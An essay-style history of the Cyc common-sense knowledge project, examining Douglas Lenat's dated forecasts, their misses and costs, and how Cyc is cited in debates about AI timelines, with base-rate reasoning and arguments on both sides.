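# Cyc as a precedent in debates about AI timelines

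## What Cyc promised, by what date, and what happened

Cyc is a project to give a computer common sense by having people write it down by hand as statements in formal logic. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp has run it since 1995. It belongs to symbolic AI, which builds programs from symbols and rules written by people instead of having them learn from data. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wrote that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised the idea of stating knowledge as sentences of logic and combining them to derive conclusions.

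Cyc comes up in debates about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when computers will be able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning for itself about ten years after the project started. Nearly twenty years in, he still expected its decisive growth to be a few years away.

### What Cyc is

Lenat began with the weakness of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from specialists to a narrow task. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called these programs brittle and gave the example of a medical rule for concluding that a patient has a symptom if the patient says yes when a doctor asks about it. The rule can fail if the patient mishears the question, misremembers or has a reason to lie. A doctor allows for this without special training, using general knowledge of memory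 and conversation. The expert system has only a label for "asked in interview", linked to nothing else. Cyc was meant to store the missing general knowledge in one place, where every program could use it.

The unit of that knowledge is the assertion, a single fact or rule. "You have to be awake to eat" is one that Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, used as an illustration. In Cyc's logical language a simple rule looks like this:

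`(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))`

Cyc's assertions include rules such as "if X is a human, X is mortal." Most assertions hold only by default and within a stated context, so an exception does not break the whole system.

The plan had three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Once the system had enough, it would gain most new knowledge by reading. When it had caught up with what people have written, it would run experiments and discover things nobody knew. The takeover point is the moment when reading and learning were to overtake hand entry, and most of the argument about Cyc as a forecast is about its date.

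### The dated record

The 1985 and 1995 forecasts below come from Lenat's own articles. The 1990 forecast comes from *Cyc*, a 2025 history by Yuxi Liu that summarises Lenat's reports from the period. Journalists reported the forecasts of 2001 and 2002. The first appears in Hiltzik's profile of the project for the Los Angeles Times, *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), and the second in The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), which condenses a CNN story. Lenat's remarks of 2016 appear in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

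| Year | Size of Cyc | Forecast or claim | Years to the takeover point | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Early prototype | 400 encyclopedia articles, then about 30,000 by 1993, for some 150 person-years | No date at the time; about 10 by Lenat's later account | The team turned from the articles to the knowledge behind them | Lenat's own text: Lenat and colleagues |
| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Takeover by 1995, at roughly 10 million | About 5 | About 1 million assertions in 1995, in a new language | Liu, from Lenat's reports and a journalist |
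| 1995 | About 1 million | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and learning in the next 10 years | Up to 10 | 1.4 million in 2001; no takeover by 2005 | Lenat's own text: Lenat |
| 2001–02 | 1.4 to 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007 | 5 to 10 | About 15 million in 2016 | Journalists: Hiltzik (size), The Kurzweil Library (forecast); also Liu |
| 2016 | About 15 million | "Doneness"; mostly specialist knowledge left to add | No date | More assertions, still no takeover | Journalists: MIT Technology Review |
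| About 2022 | About 30 million | None | No date | 2,000 person-years and $200 million spent | Liu |

The 1985 plan was specific enough to check. First, a small group of AI researchers would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each article, they would write out the stated facts, attach each fact to the most general concept it applied to, and add whatever the author had assumed the reader already knew.

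That last step took the most work. Lenat and colleagues used a pair of sentences from the AI pioneer John McCarthy: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. For a program to infer this, the team had to supply facts such as that people react only to events they are aware of, that a person must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their rivals. To explain why news travels, they had to go deeper, into a hierarchy of human motives.

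The second phase, from 1988 to 1993, was to go much faster. Between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would add the remaining 99 percent of the articles by copying the nearest existing entry and editing the differences. For example, they would create the entry for Britannia metal by editing a copy of the entry for pewter. At one paragraph per person per day, 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years, or thirty people working for five years.

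In the autumn of 1985, an average new article still required the team to create dozens of new common-sense concepts. The estimate depended on their guess that the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles, after the first few thousand. They also said that if examples of all 400 article types were not within reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project.

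The 1985 paper by Lenat and colleagues mentions reading only as one of several fallbacks. If the encyclopedia looked out of reach at the end of the decade, they might connect Cyc to a language program and let it "read" some of the remaining articles. Ten years later, Lenat gave a different account. He wrote that the plan from the early 1980s had been to handcraft a million axioms as a critical mass, after which language understanding and machine learning would collect further knowledge, "beginning in the mid-1990s". Only the later article gives a date for this change, and it does so as a recollection, so the 1985 paper is not a source for the claim that Cyc was promised to be reading by 1995.

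The team switched from encoding the printed words of encyclopedia articles to encoding the unprinted assumptions around them, a shift Liu describes as "from the black to the white". Later progress figures count assertions rather than articles, so it is hard to judge whether the team met its target of 30,000 articles.

Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha made the boldest forecast in 1990. According to Liu, their midterm report described the project as on schedule, with about a million assertions in place, and expected to finish priming Cyc with knowledge by 1995. Liu also quotes the journalist Paul Wallich, who wrote in 1991 that Cyc would reach the break-even level of about ten million facts in 1994 or 1995. After that, Cyc was supposed to acquire knowledge more easily by reading than from its engineers. Lenat and Guha also envisioned a time around 2000 when nobody would think of having a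 computer without Cyc.

According to Liu's summary, the team estimated that its million assertions covered 0.1 percent of common sense and that the pump needed 10 to 50 percent. If coverage grew in proportion to the number of assertions, the pump would need 100 to 500 million, far more than the ten million Wallich reported. Proportion may be the wrong method, since the team expected the first assertions to be the most useful. Still, the size of the task was uncertain by a factor of ten or more when the date looked firm.

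In November 1995 the count was about a million, the same as five years earlier, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the team rewrote the language used to represent Cyc's knowledge around 1990. If they were comparable, five years without growth against a forecast of tenfold growth would be the worst miss in the record. The old format attached facts to concepts as entries in named slots. It was poorly suited to statements that relate three things at once, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and to statements about what one party believes another party wants. Lenat moved to predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic, with extensions. Liu treats the change as a reset, after which the staff entered the knowledge again by hand.

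Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring, and his argument has merit. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Recording separately that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair would take about a million rules. One general rule about professions, plus a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors", covers the same facts. A knowledge base can therefore improve without its count rising, which weakens the 1990–95 comparison as a measure of effort or quality. It matters less for the forecast, which predicted an event, the takeover point, that had not happened by the end of 1995. Lenat wrote then that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that hopes for the next ten years were very high.

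According to Hiltzik, Cyc had grown to 1.4 million assertions by the summer of 2001, after 17 years and an estimated 500 person-years of work. Lenat called the work "a 20-year detour to pull the mattress off the road". Public contributions were supposed to end the detour. Cycorp was about to release part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, which outsiders would be able to add to. Lenat drew a graph for the journalist Clive Thompson, whose article Liu quotes. It showed Cyc's knowledge starting to grow much faster in 2001, as thousands or millions of volunteers joined in, and levelling off some ten years later, when Cyc would have read everything there was to read. Liu gives the projected milestones as 10 million assertions entered in 2002, 100 million in total by 2007, and everything humanity collectively knows by 2011.

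The CNN story of April 2002 includes the same middle step, that in five years Cyc would hold 100 million things, about as many as a typical person knows. The Kurzweil Library quotes Lenat as adding, "It's difficult to predict the course thereafter."

Volunteers came in far smaller numbers. Stanford Magazine put Cyc at some 1.5 million assertions after 18 years, in about 2002. The public was supposed to supply ten million that year. In 2005 Cycorp tried a web game in which players judged whether statements were true, but Liu found no figure for what it collected. The company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017. More than 25 years into the project, the total was 5 million, according to a David Auerbach article reproduced in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*. Auerbach compared this with the 100 million that Lenat had said Cyc would need to reason like a human.

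In March 2016 Lenat announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use. "Part of the reason is the doneness of Cyc," he told MIT Technology Review, and said that most of what remained to be added was specific to fields such as finance or oncology. A magazine profile from the same month, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), gave Cyc's size as 15 million rules, 15 percent of the number Lenat had named in 2002.

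"Done" here meant that the general knowledge was broad enough to sell, not that Cyc had begun to learn by reading. People still did the reading when Cyc took in a new field. Michael Stewart, who ran Lucid, the company that was to market the system, described the process: "We interview subject-matter experts, and also peruse documentation of the company". Nine years later, Liu found that the translation of English into Cyc's logic was unfinished and that there had been no progress on discovery by experiment.

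Lenat died in 2023. Cycorp has continued to operate in Austin, and by late 2024 it was selling "Machine Reasoning AI" for hospital operations and supply chains. In September 2026, its website still presented it as an active business.

### What it cost

The figures for effort are consistent with each other. Lenat counted 100 person-years by 1995, Hiltzik 500 by 2001, and Liu 2,000 by about 2022. The last figure is thirteen times the 1985 estimate, but that estimate covered only the staff who would copy and edit one small encyclopedia. It left out the slower work on the first 400 articles and all work beyond the encyclopedia.

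The amount spent is harder to establish. Hiltzik reported $50 million by 2001 and Liu $200 million by about 2022, and both figures work out to $100,000 per person-year. Cycorp now puts spending in the first decade alone at $100 million. Divided by Lenat's own figure of 100 person-years, that would be $1 million per person-year, so the company's figure is either too high or counts something else.

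By the same figures, each assertion took far less labor after 2001. Between 1995 and 2001 the project used about 400 person-years to add some 400,000 assertions, or roughly two working hours each. Liu reports a similar estimate from Lenat of 80 minutes per rule, including testing. From 2001 to 2022 the project used another 1,500 person-years to add more than 28 million assertions, or about six minutes each. At 80 minutes each, 30 million assertions would have taken some 20,000 person-years, ten times what the project used.

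Adding knowledge to Cyc therefore became much cheaper, and a defender of Cyc could see this as a partial, late arrival of the primed pump. Liu, who dates the drop in cost to around 2015, allows for that reading but also suggests that most additions after 2015 may have served particular customers, since business rules that a company has already written down are easier to formalise than common knowledge about, say, fruit. Stewart's description of interviews and documents supports this second explanation.

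### How far away the takeover point was

According to Lenat's later account, the takeover point was expected about ten years away when the project began. In 1990 it was expected in five years, in 1995 within ten, and in 2001–02 in five to ten, depending on whether one uses the 100 million assertions forecast for 2007 or the completed reading forecast for 2011. The forecast distance thus stayed at roughly five to ten years for about seventeen years. Between 1990 and 2002, the nearer target date slipped twelve years, from 1995 to 2007.

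The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc would need also grew, from a million axioms in Lenat's recollection of the original plan to ten million in Wallich's 1991 report and 100 million in 2002. To reach 100 million on time, Cyc would have had to grow about 67-fold in five years, more than doubling every year. It grew about twentyfold in the following twenty years. Liu finds that the count has doubled about every six years over the project's life. At that pace, it would reach 100 million around 2032.

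These milestones differ in kind, which limits how precise the calculation can be. The 1985 target was an amount of encoded text, and the 1990 target was the takeover itself. In 1995, Lenat expressed a hope that the change would come at some point in a ten-year period. The 2007 target was a number of assertions, most of which volunteers would enter, so it marks the takeover point only if we assume that a system with as much knowledge as a typical person could also read.

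The evidence is also uneven. Both five-year figures, for 1990 and for 2002, come through Liu or journalists. The first postponement is better supported, because the original plan and the later date both appear in a single article by Lenat. Reading and learning were supposed to start contributing in the mid-1990s, but at the end of 1995 he was looking to the next ten years for them.

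## The case for citing Cyc as a warning about confident AI forecasts

Sceptics of short timelines point out that AI researchers with expertise, funding and working programs have predicted dates for general AI, or for the step that would lead to it, and that those dates passed without the predictions coming true. They conclude that outsiders should give less weight to the confidence of researchers with the same advantages who predict dates now. This argument does not require AGI to be impossible, or even distant.

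Readers may learn little from experts' predictions of when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that these predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If expertise helped with dates, we would expect the experts' dates to differ from the others in some way.

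Cyc is a better warning than most of the famous failed forecasts, which were remarks in a lecture or essay by someone who then went on with other work. Lenat led one project using one method, put milestones in writing and revised them for decades. The usual excuses for a missed forecast are also weaker, because nobody cancelled Cyc or replaced its leader, and Lenat had almost forty years to work on it after planning on about ten.

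Liu suggests that such people predict dates that are too early because nobody takes on a forty-year project to build AGI without being far too optimistic about it. If so, the people who know a project best often joined it because they were optimistic.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether Lenat's optimism was justified. Davis (2016) explained in *Evaluating CYC* why they found the system so hard to test. Cyc has no particular task, so there is no natural benchmark for it. Because people wrote the assertions by hand, nearly all of them are presumably true, but it is unclear how much of common sense they cover, and nobody has a list of common sense to check them against. Any serious evaluation would also need the Cyc team's help. So when Lenat put the takeover point five or ten years away, most of the evidence for it was his own judgement.

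The argument has a gap, since Lenat's best-documented dates were for the takeover point and not for AGI. But Liu cites press reports from 1997 and 1998 that put a "generally intelligent artifact" at 2020 or 2025, and Cyc met neither date. A sceptic can also argue from the takeover point alone, because under Lenat's own plan Cyc had to learn to read before it could become generally intelligent.

### What writers use Cyc to argue

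Most writers who cite Cyc are arguing about whether people can build intelligence by writing down facts and rules, so a reader has to assemble much of the case about forecasts from the record.

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos comes closest to citing Cyc for its predicted dates. Douban's *读 Pedro Domingos《The Master Algorithm》*, a reader's notes on his 2015 book, reproduces the passage. Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". He wrote that Lenat had confidently predicted success within a decade, and that thirty years later Cyc was still growing and still lacked common-sense reasoning. This somewhat simplifies the forecast, which was that Cyc would begin learning for itself within ten years, not that it would solve AI. Domingos ended the passage by turning to method, writing that Lenat had started to fill Cyc from the web because there was no other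 way.

Davis called this wording harsh and noted that Domingos thinks little of any knowledge-based method. But he found much the same opinion common among knowledge representation researchers, who might have been Cyc's natural allies. Davis mentioned the original ten-year plan only in passing. His main complaint was that hardly anyone outside Cycorp used the system, and that it was hard to name anything interesting it had done. He acknowledged that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for it for thirty years.

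Liu's history gives the most weight to missed dates. Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), contrasts Lenat's "repeated predictions of imminent breakthrough" with a breakthrough that never came. But Liu describes the essay as an obituary for "the greatest monument to logical AGI", and its subject is the failure of a way of building AI. Liu blames the method and the project's isolation, and thinks neural networks have succeeded at much of what Lenat said they could not do. A reader could therefore agree with Liu and still expect AGI soon.

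The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's prediction of failure did not depend on Cyc missing any dates. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that AI built on facts and rules had become a "degenerating research program". The term comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. It describes an approach that starts with impressive results in a limited domain, then stalls when researchers try to extend it.

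Dreyfus thought the cause was that common sense is mostly know-how. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster sees the right move at once. Dreyfus saw no reason to think grandmasters still follow the beginner's rules unconsciously. If everyday understanding is like the grandmaster's, a longer list of facts will not produce it.

Dreyfus published this forecast before Lenat's takeover date of 1994 or 1995, and it proved more accurate than Lenat's about Cyc's kind of AI. It was also narrower than a general doubt about AI dates, since Dreyfus welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples, as a more plausible alternative to symbols and rules.

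Other writers of the 1990s also treated Cyc as a test of an idea. Copeland (1997), in *CYC*, called it the "severest test yet" of the hypothesis that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) places Cyc at the end of a philosophical line that runs from Leibniz through Kant and Husserl to Marvin Minsky's "frames", data structures that list the facts a program needs about a kind of thing.

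Cyc's defenders also make arguments about method. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's view that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Wolfram fully agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, and thought the open questions were how to encode and use it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) cites Cyc as the model for a goal that persists in the field. Michael Witbrock, formerly a senior figure at Cycorp, is one of its 32 authors.

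Writers on Cyc thus treat it mainly as a lesson about method. Domingos and Liu both hold the missed dates against Lenat, but neither works out what those misses imply for other people's forecasts about different kinds of systems. That inference is part of the wider debate about timelines, where Cyc appears alongside older and more famous forecasts.

### The forecasts that usually accompany Cyc

Several of these forecasts look different when read in context. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

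Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed predictions often date the sentence to 1965 and omit what follows it. Simon went on to write that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough and changeable surroundings, such as some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like AGI.

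The correction is only partial. Comparative advantage is about relative productivity, so people could have it in some jobs even if machines were able to do every job. Simon still predicted machines with that ability, and they did not exist by 1980. But the working world he expected in 1980 was much less dramatic than the quotation suggests.

Simon's forecast in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years is easier to score. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, notes that it took forty years, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

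Minsky, who led the AI project at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Dreyfus quotes a shortened version and contrasts it with Minsky's 1982 remark to a reporter that the AI problem was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s without the forecast coming true.

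A more extreme quotation is disputed. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". The article's other errors support his denial. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described abilities far beyond anything the robot could do. The quotation still circulates, and Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) repeats it from a list in Slate.

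Sceptics have a better example in I. J. Good, a British mathematician whom they cite less often. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, plus or minus ten years. Over those eight years, his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years to 24. This resembles Lenat's record more closely than anything Simon or Minsky said, although Good gave wide error bars and was not running a project.

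None of these men spoke for the field. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Roughly three in four expected it to take more than 20 years, at a time when AI researchers are usually said to have been promising human-level machines within a decade or two.

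The usual account of the 1980s expert-systems boom needs a larger correction. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but concludes that the enthusiasm was mainly for narrow, useful products, not for AGI. One such program, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The collection of published forecasts he studied has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

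Researchers were also warning one another. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott said that expectations might be too high and that the field needed discipline to prevent an "AI Winter". Lenat started Cyc that same year, at a consortium that American companies had formed in response to a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers. He was unusually confident for the time, so his views don't represent expert opinion in the 1980s well. But his case also shows that warnings within the field did not stop a respected researcher from overclaiming.

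### Turning missed dates into a number

A base rate is how often something has happened in past cases of the same kind, and those cases make up the reference class. With only a few cases, Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to get an estimate. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at

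(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no trials, this gives 1/2. If we count Simon's 1960 forecast, Minsky's 1967 forecast and Cyc as three trials, all misses, the estimated chance that the next confident date will be right is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 1/5. If we count five Cyc dates separately (the mid-1990s of the original plan, then 1995, 2005, 2007 and 2011), there are seven misses and the estimate falls to 1/9. Either figure would only be a starting point, which a forecaster's evidence could raise or lower.

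The step from 1/5 to 1/9 is hard to justify. The rule assumes that trials are independent once the underlying success rate is fixed. Lenat's were not, because all five dates depended on the idea that enough hand-entered knowledge would let Cyc learn by reading. If that idea was wrong in 1995, it would still be wrong in 2007, so outsiders learned little from the second miss that they had not learned from the first. Two of the five dates, the mid-1990s and 1995, are also nearly the same.

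Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated results. If *k* results have an average correlation of *r*, they count as about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, Lenat's five misses count as about 1.7, and the estimate becomes roughly 18 percent. With a correlation of 1, they count as a single miss, and the estimate returns to 1/5. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but forty years of Cyc clearly add much less to the count than five independent misses would.

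The weight Cyc deserves also depends on who makes the next forecast. For a sixth date from Lenat, the natural reference class is his own five misses, and the rule gives a 1/7 chance of success without counting Simon or Minsky. For a date from someone else who uses a different method, Cyc counts as one case, or perhaps slightly less. Domingos describes Minsky as an ardent supporter of Cyc, so Minsky and Lenat, who account for two of the three trials, shared some convictions.

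Selection is a more serious problem than correlation. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* describes itself as a curated list of forecasts that turned out far too optimistic, meant to help calibrate expectations about current ones. Only failed forecasts could get on the list, so it would look the same whether experts were right one time in ten or nine times in ten. If three successful forecasts belong beside the three misses above, Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 1/2, the same as it gives with no evidence. Such lists can show that well-informed people are sometimes confidently wrong by decades, but not how often.

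To get a rate, we would need forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. The 65 that Muehlhauser examined come closer to this, but most come from a few circles. Five are by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 19 from others (he prints 29, apparently a slip, since the groups would then total 75). Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original collection, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the futurist group. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with other contacts, for instance in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern. Armstrong and Sotala used an earlier version of the same collection, so their finding about experts has the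 same weakness.

Any such collection is also skewed because the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that optimists had more reason to give one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. That was a sensible judgement, but it cannot be scored as a hit because he gave no year.

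In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, avoided the problem by counting time instead of forecasts. His simplest version treats every year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that did not produce AGI. Under Laplace's rule, the 64 failures from 1957 to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance over the sixteen years to 2036. Davidson thought the unadjusted rule unsuitable because it would have given AGI an even chance in the first year of research. After adjusting the starting assumption and also trying research effort and computing power as the unit, he settled on about 8 percent by 2036. A count of years treats every year without AGI the same, whether or not anyone had forecast AGI for that year, so Lenat's missed dates don't affect the result.

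## The case that the comparison is unfair to Lenat

Lenat ran a research project, and most of what he published about its future was a plan of work. His supporters can argue that he expected the work to take decades, wrote down beforehand how it might fail, and built something that customers paid for. Much of this is true, but some of the best evidence for it is what Lenat said years later.

### How long Lenat expected it to take

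In 1985 Lenat and colleagues wrote that they would build the knowledge base "over the coming decade" and called Cyc a "decade-long effort", but they did not expect to be finished with AI by then. If the project succeeded, the systematic entry of other material, such as newspapers and children's stories, would follow in the mid and late 1990s. They expected products in the same years, including teaching software and "knowledge utilities" modelled on electric utilities. A reader in 1985 could expect a foundation by about 1995 and products soon after, but not a machine with human-level intelligence.

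Most of the evidence for a longer plan comes from later accounts. By 2006, Cycorp's researchers were describing the original vision as a series of three ten-year efforts, one for each stage of the plan, with each taking two to ten person-centuries. Wolfram, who knew Lenat in the 1980s, recalled in 2023 that people had expected Cyc to need a few thousand person-years. The 1985 paper gives a time horizon of "roughly one decade" and has no thirty-year schedule.

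If the later account is right, critics are wrong to say that Lenat expected general intelligence within ten years. But even on that account, Cyc missed a deadline, because three ten-year stages starting in 1984 would have it moving from hand entry to learning through language by 1994. The labor estimate was more accurate than the schedule. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) put the effort so far at 600 person-years, well within the 200 to 1,000 allowed for the first stage, though that stage was already eight years late.

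Lenat's clearest long-range forecast dates from 1990, when he and Guha described a best outcome in which every computer sold by 2015 would have common sense. This was inconsistent with their expectation that Cyc would be standard on computers by around 2000. Lenat spoke of decades when he described AI in everyday use, but sceptics count the five or ten years he gave for Cyc to start learning for itself.

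### The tests Lenat set in 1985

Lenat and colleagues ended their 1985 paper with eight goals, and for each they said how to measure progress and what to do if it failed. A one-line prediction gives readers no way to check progress before the deadline.

| Goal | Measure | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|
| A language that can express everything in the encyclopedia | How often new articles force additions to the language | Redesign it, perhaps as a simpler language with clumsier statements |
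| A graphical editor for the knowledge base | Faster entry than with a text editor | Change the graphics or improve the text editor |
| Useful analogies | How often they help staff enter knowledge, or help a program that is stuck | Rethink how analogy works, or conclude that it matters less than expected |
| An example of each of the 400 article types | One of each type, with about 10,000 concepts in all | Rethink the entire project |
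| Most of the common sense behind the encyclopedia | How many new concepts each article requires | Give entry staff tools for adding common sense; perhaps reorganise the knowledge |
| Entry by lightly trained staff | Speed and consistency | Change selection and training; continued failure "could be fatal" |
| The whole encyclopedia | Amount encoded | "Serious replanning" if not close after about ten years |
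| Better performance from other AI programs | Gain when connected to Cyc | Perhaps wait until Cyc nears its final size |

The team carried out its planned redesign of the language around 1990. In 1995, Lenat explained the change by pointing to the kinds of statement that the old format handled badly. He did not say how often new articles had required additions, the measure he had set, so it is unclear whether the planned test prompted the redesign.

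The 400 article types were the most important milestone, because failure there was supposed to call the whole project into question. By 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts, ten times the number expected at that milestone. But the milestone was about covering every type of article, and outsiders couldn't tell whether Cyc did. In 2016 Davis was still asking whether the 400 articles remained a goal, how close the team was to it, and whether it was too ill-defined to assess.

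Lenat also expected a great deal from analogy. He thought Cyc would notice, for example, that medical treatment resembles warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators, it could suggest a medical version and fill in most of the details. He and his colleagues warned that their ideas about analogy might not scale up. Ten years later, Lenat barely mentioned analogy in his account of the project's technical lessons and applications.

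The plan to use lightly trained staff seems to have failed outright. In 2002 the people teaching Cyc were still specialists, known as ontological engineers. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a Cycorp sales overview, credited the rules to a large team of computer scientists, linguists, philosophers and logicians who had worked "painstakingly" for 35 years. Lenat had said that continued failure here could be fatal, but the project survived, partly because Cycorp had found another way to support itself, by building systems for individual customers.

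The last goal in the table was almost impossible to fail. If other programs gained nothing from Cyc, the team could conclude, perhaps correctly, that Cyc was still too small, and they could have concluded this at any point before it reached its final size.

If the team ever scored itself against the whole list, the results did not reach the people best placed to use them. In 2016, Davis asked how Cycorp evaluated Cyc internally and what it had found. At that time, the last extensive description of the system was a book from 1990. Lenat therefore deserves credit for saying in advance what would count as failure, but not for publicly holding the project to that standard.

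### "Little chance of success"

In 1995 Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started the project knowing they had "little chance of success". If he had given low odds in 1985, the missed dates would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts in which lower is better, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance scores 0.01, and one who gave it 90 percent scores 0.81.

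But the low odds come from Lenat's later recollection. In 1985 he and his colleagues admitted that they might "fail in some ways", and they called the idea that AI already knew enough to build Cyc both extremely humble and extremely brash. They expected to learn useful lessons even if parts of the plan failed. They were acknowledging risk, without saying that failure was likely. By 1990 Lenat and Guha described the project as on schedule and the takeover as about five years away. Anyone who defends Lenat on the grounds that his expectations were modest has to explain why he sounded more confident halfway through the project than he later remembered being at the start.

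### Good, better and best

In 1990, Lenat and Guha also ranked the possible outcomes for Cyc. In a "good" outcome, the field would learn whether the symbolic approach was flawed. In a "better" one, Cyc would become a standard tool for AI research. In the "best" one, it would become the foundation of the first true AI agent, and every computer sold by 2015 would have common sense.

The best outcome did not happen, though at least one distinguished researcher, Marvin Minsky, believed in it for a while. In 1992 he sent Wolfram a draft of a science fiction novel in which a robot relies on a "CYC-9" knowledge base. Wolfram recalled that Minsky had doubts about the technical details but thought Cyc was one of the few AI projects of the time that made sense.

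Cyc did not become a standard research tool either. Davis found that researchers who needed knowledge about the world turned to Wikipedia, WordNet (a database of English words and their relations) or almost anything else before Cyc. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract algebra from Wikipedia articles. The dust jacket of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book credited them with the second edition of an *Ontological Engineers Handbook*, dated 1997. They later said this was the publisher's joke, though they thought something like it was exactly what the field needed. Davis noted that no edition of the handbook had appeared.

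The "good" outcome is harder to judge. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Stanford Magazine in 2002 that he knew of nobody else trying to master all of common sense, so Cyc was nearly the only experiment of its kind. Wolfram called it a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. But he never managed to use the system, and Davis thought the team had learned an enormous amount about representation that it had not published. Cyc strongly suggested that hand-written logic was not enough, but it was much less helpful in showing whether the problem was the logic, the amount of knowledge, the search for inferences or the management of the project.

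Cyc reached at most the lowest of the three levels in the project's own ranking. This still matters for the fairness of the comparison because Lenat had told readers that a negative result would be worth having, so someone who calls Cyc a failed experiment is using a category he supplied.

### Lenat on false predictions

Lenat discussed failed forecasts himself in March 2006, at a Stanford symposium on what had gone wrong in AI. He advertised a talk on how people are led into making false predictions, the ten main reasons AI was so far behind schedule, and his own part in it, "good, bad, and ugly". In *The Voice of the Turtle*, the article based on the talk, he asked readers to treat it as a record of a light-hearted discussion among colleagues, not as scholarship.

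To his credit, Lenat raised the question of his own part, but his main explanation did not challenge his plan. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, the abstract of a talk from late 2006 or after, he wrote that "the short answer" to what was holding AI up was that computers lacked the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. Cyc existed to solve this problem. Although he had studied why people make false predictions, he added that the situation was "finally" changing and promised a realistic timetable for achieving AI.

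### What customers used Cyc for

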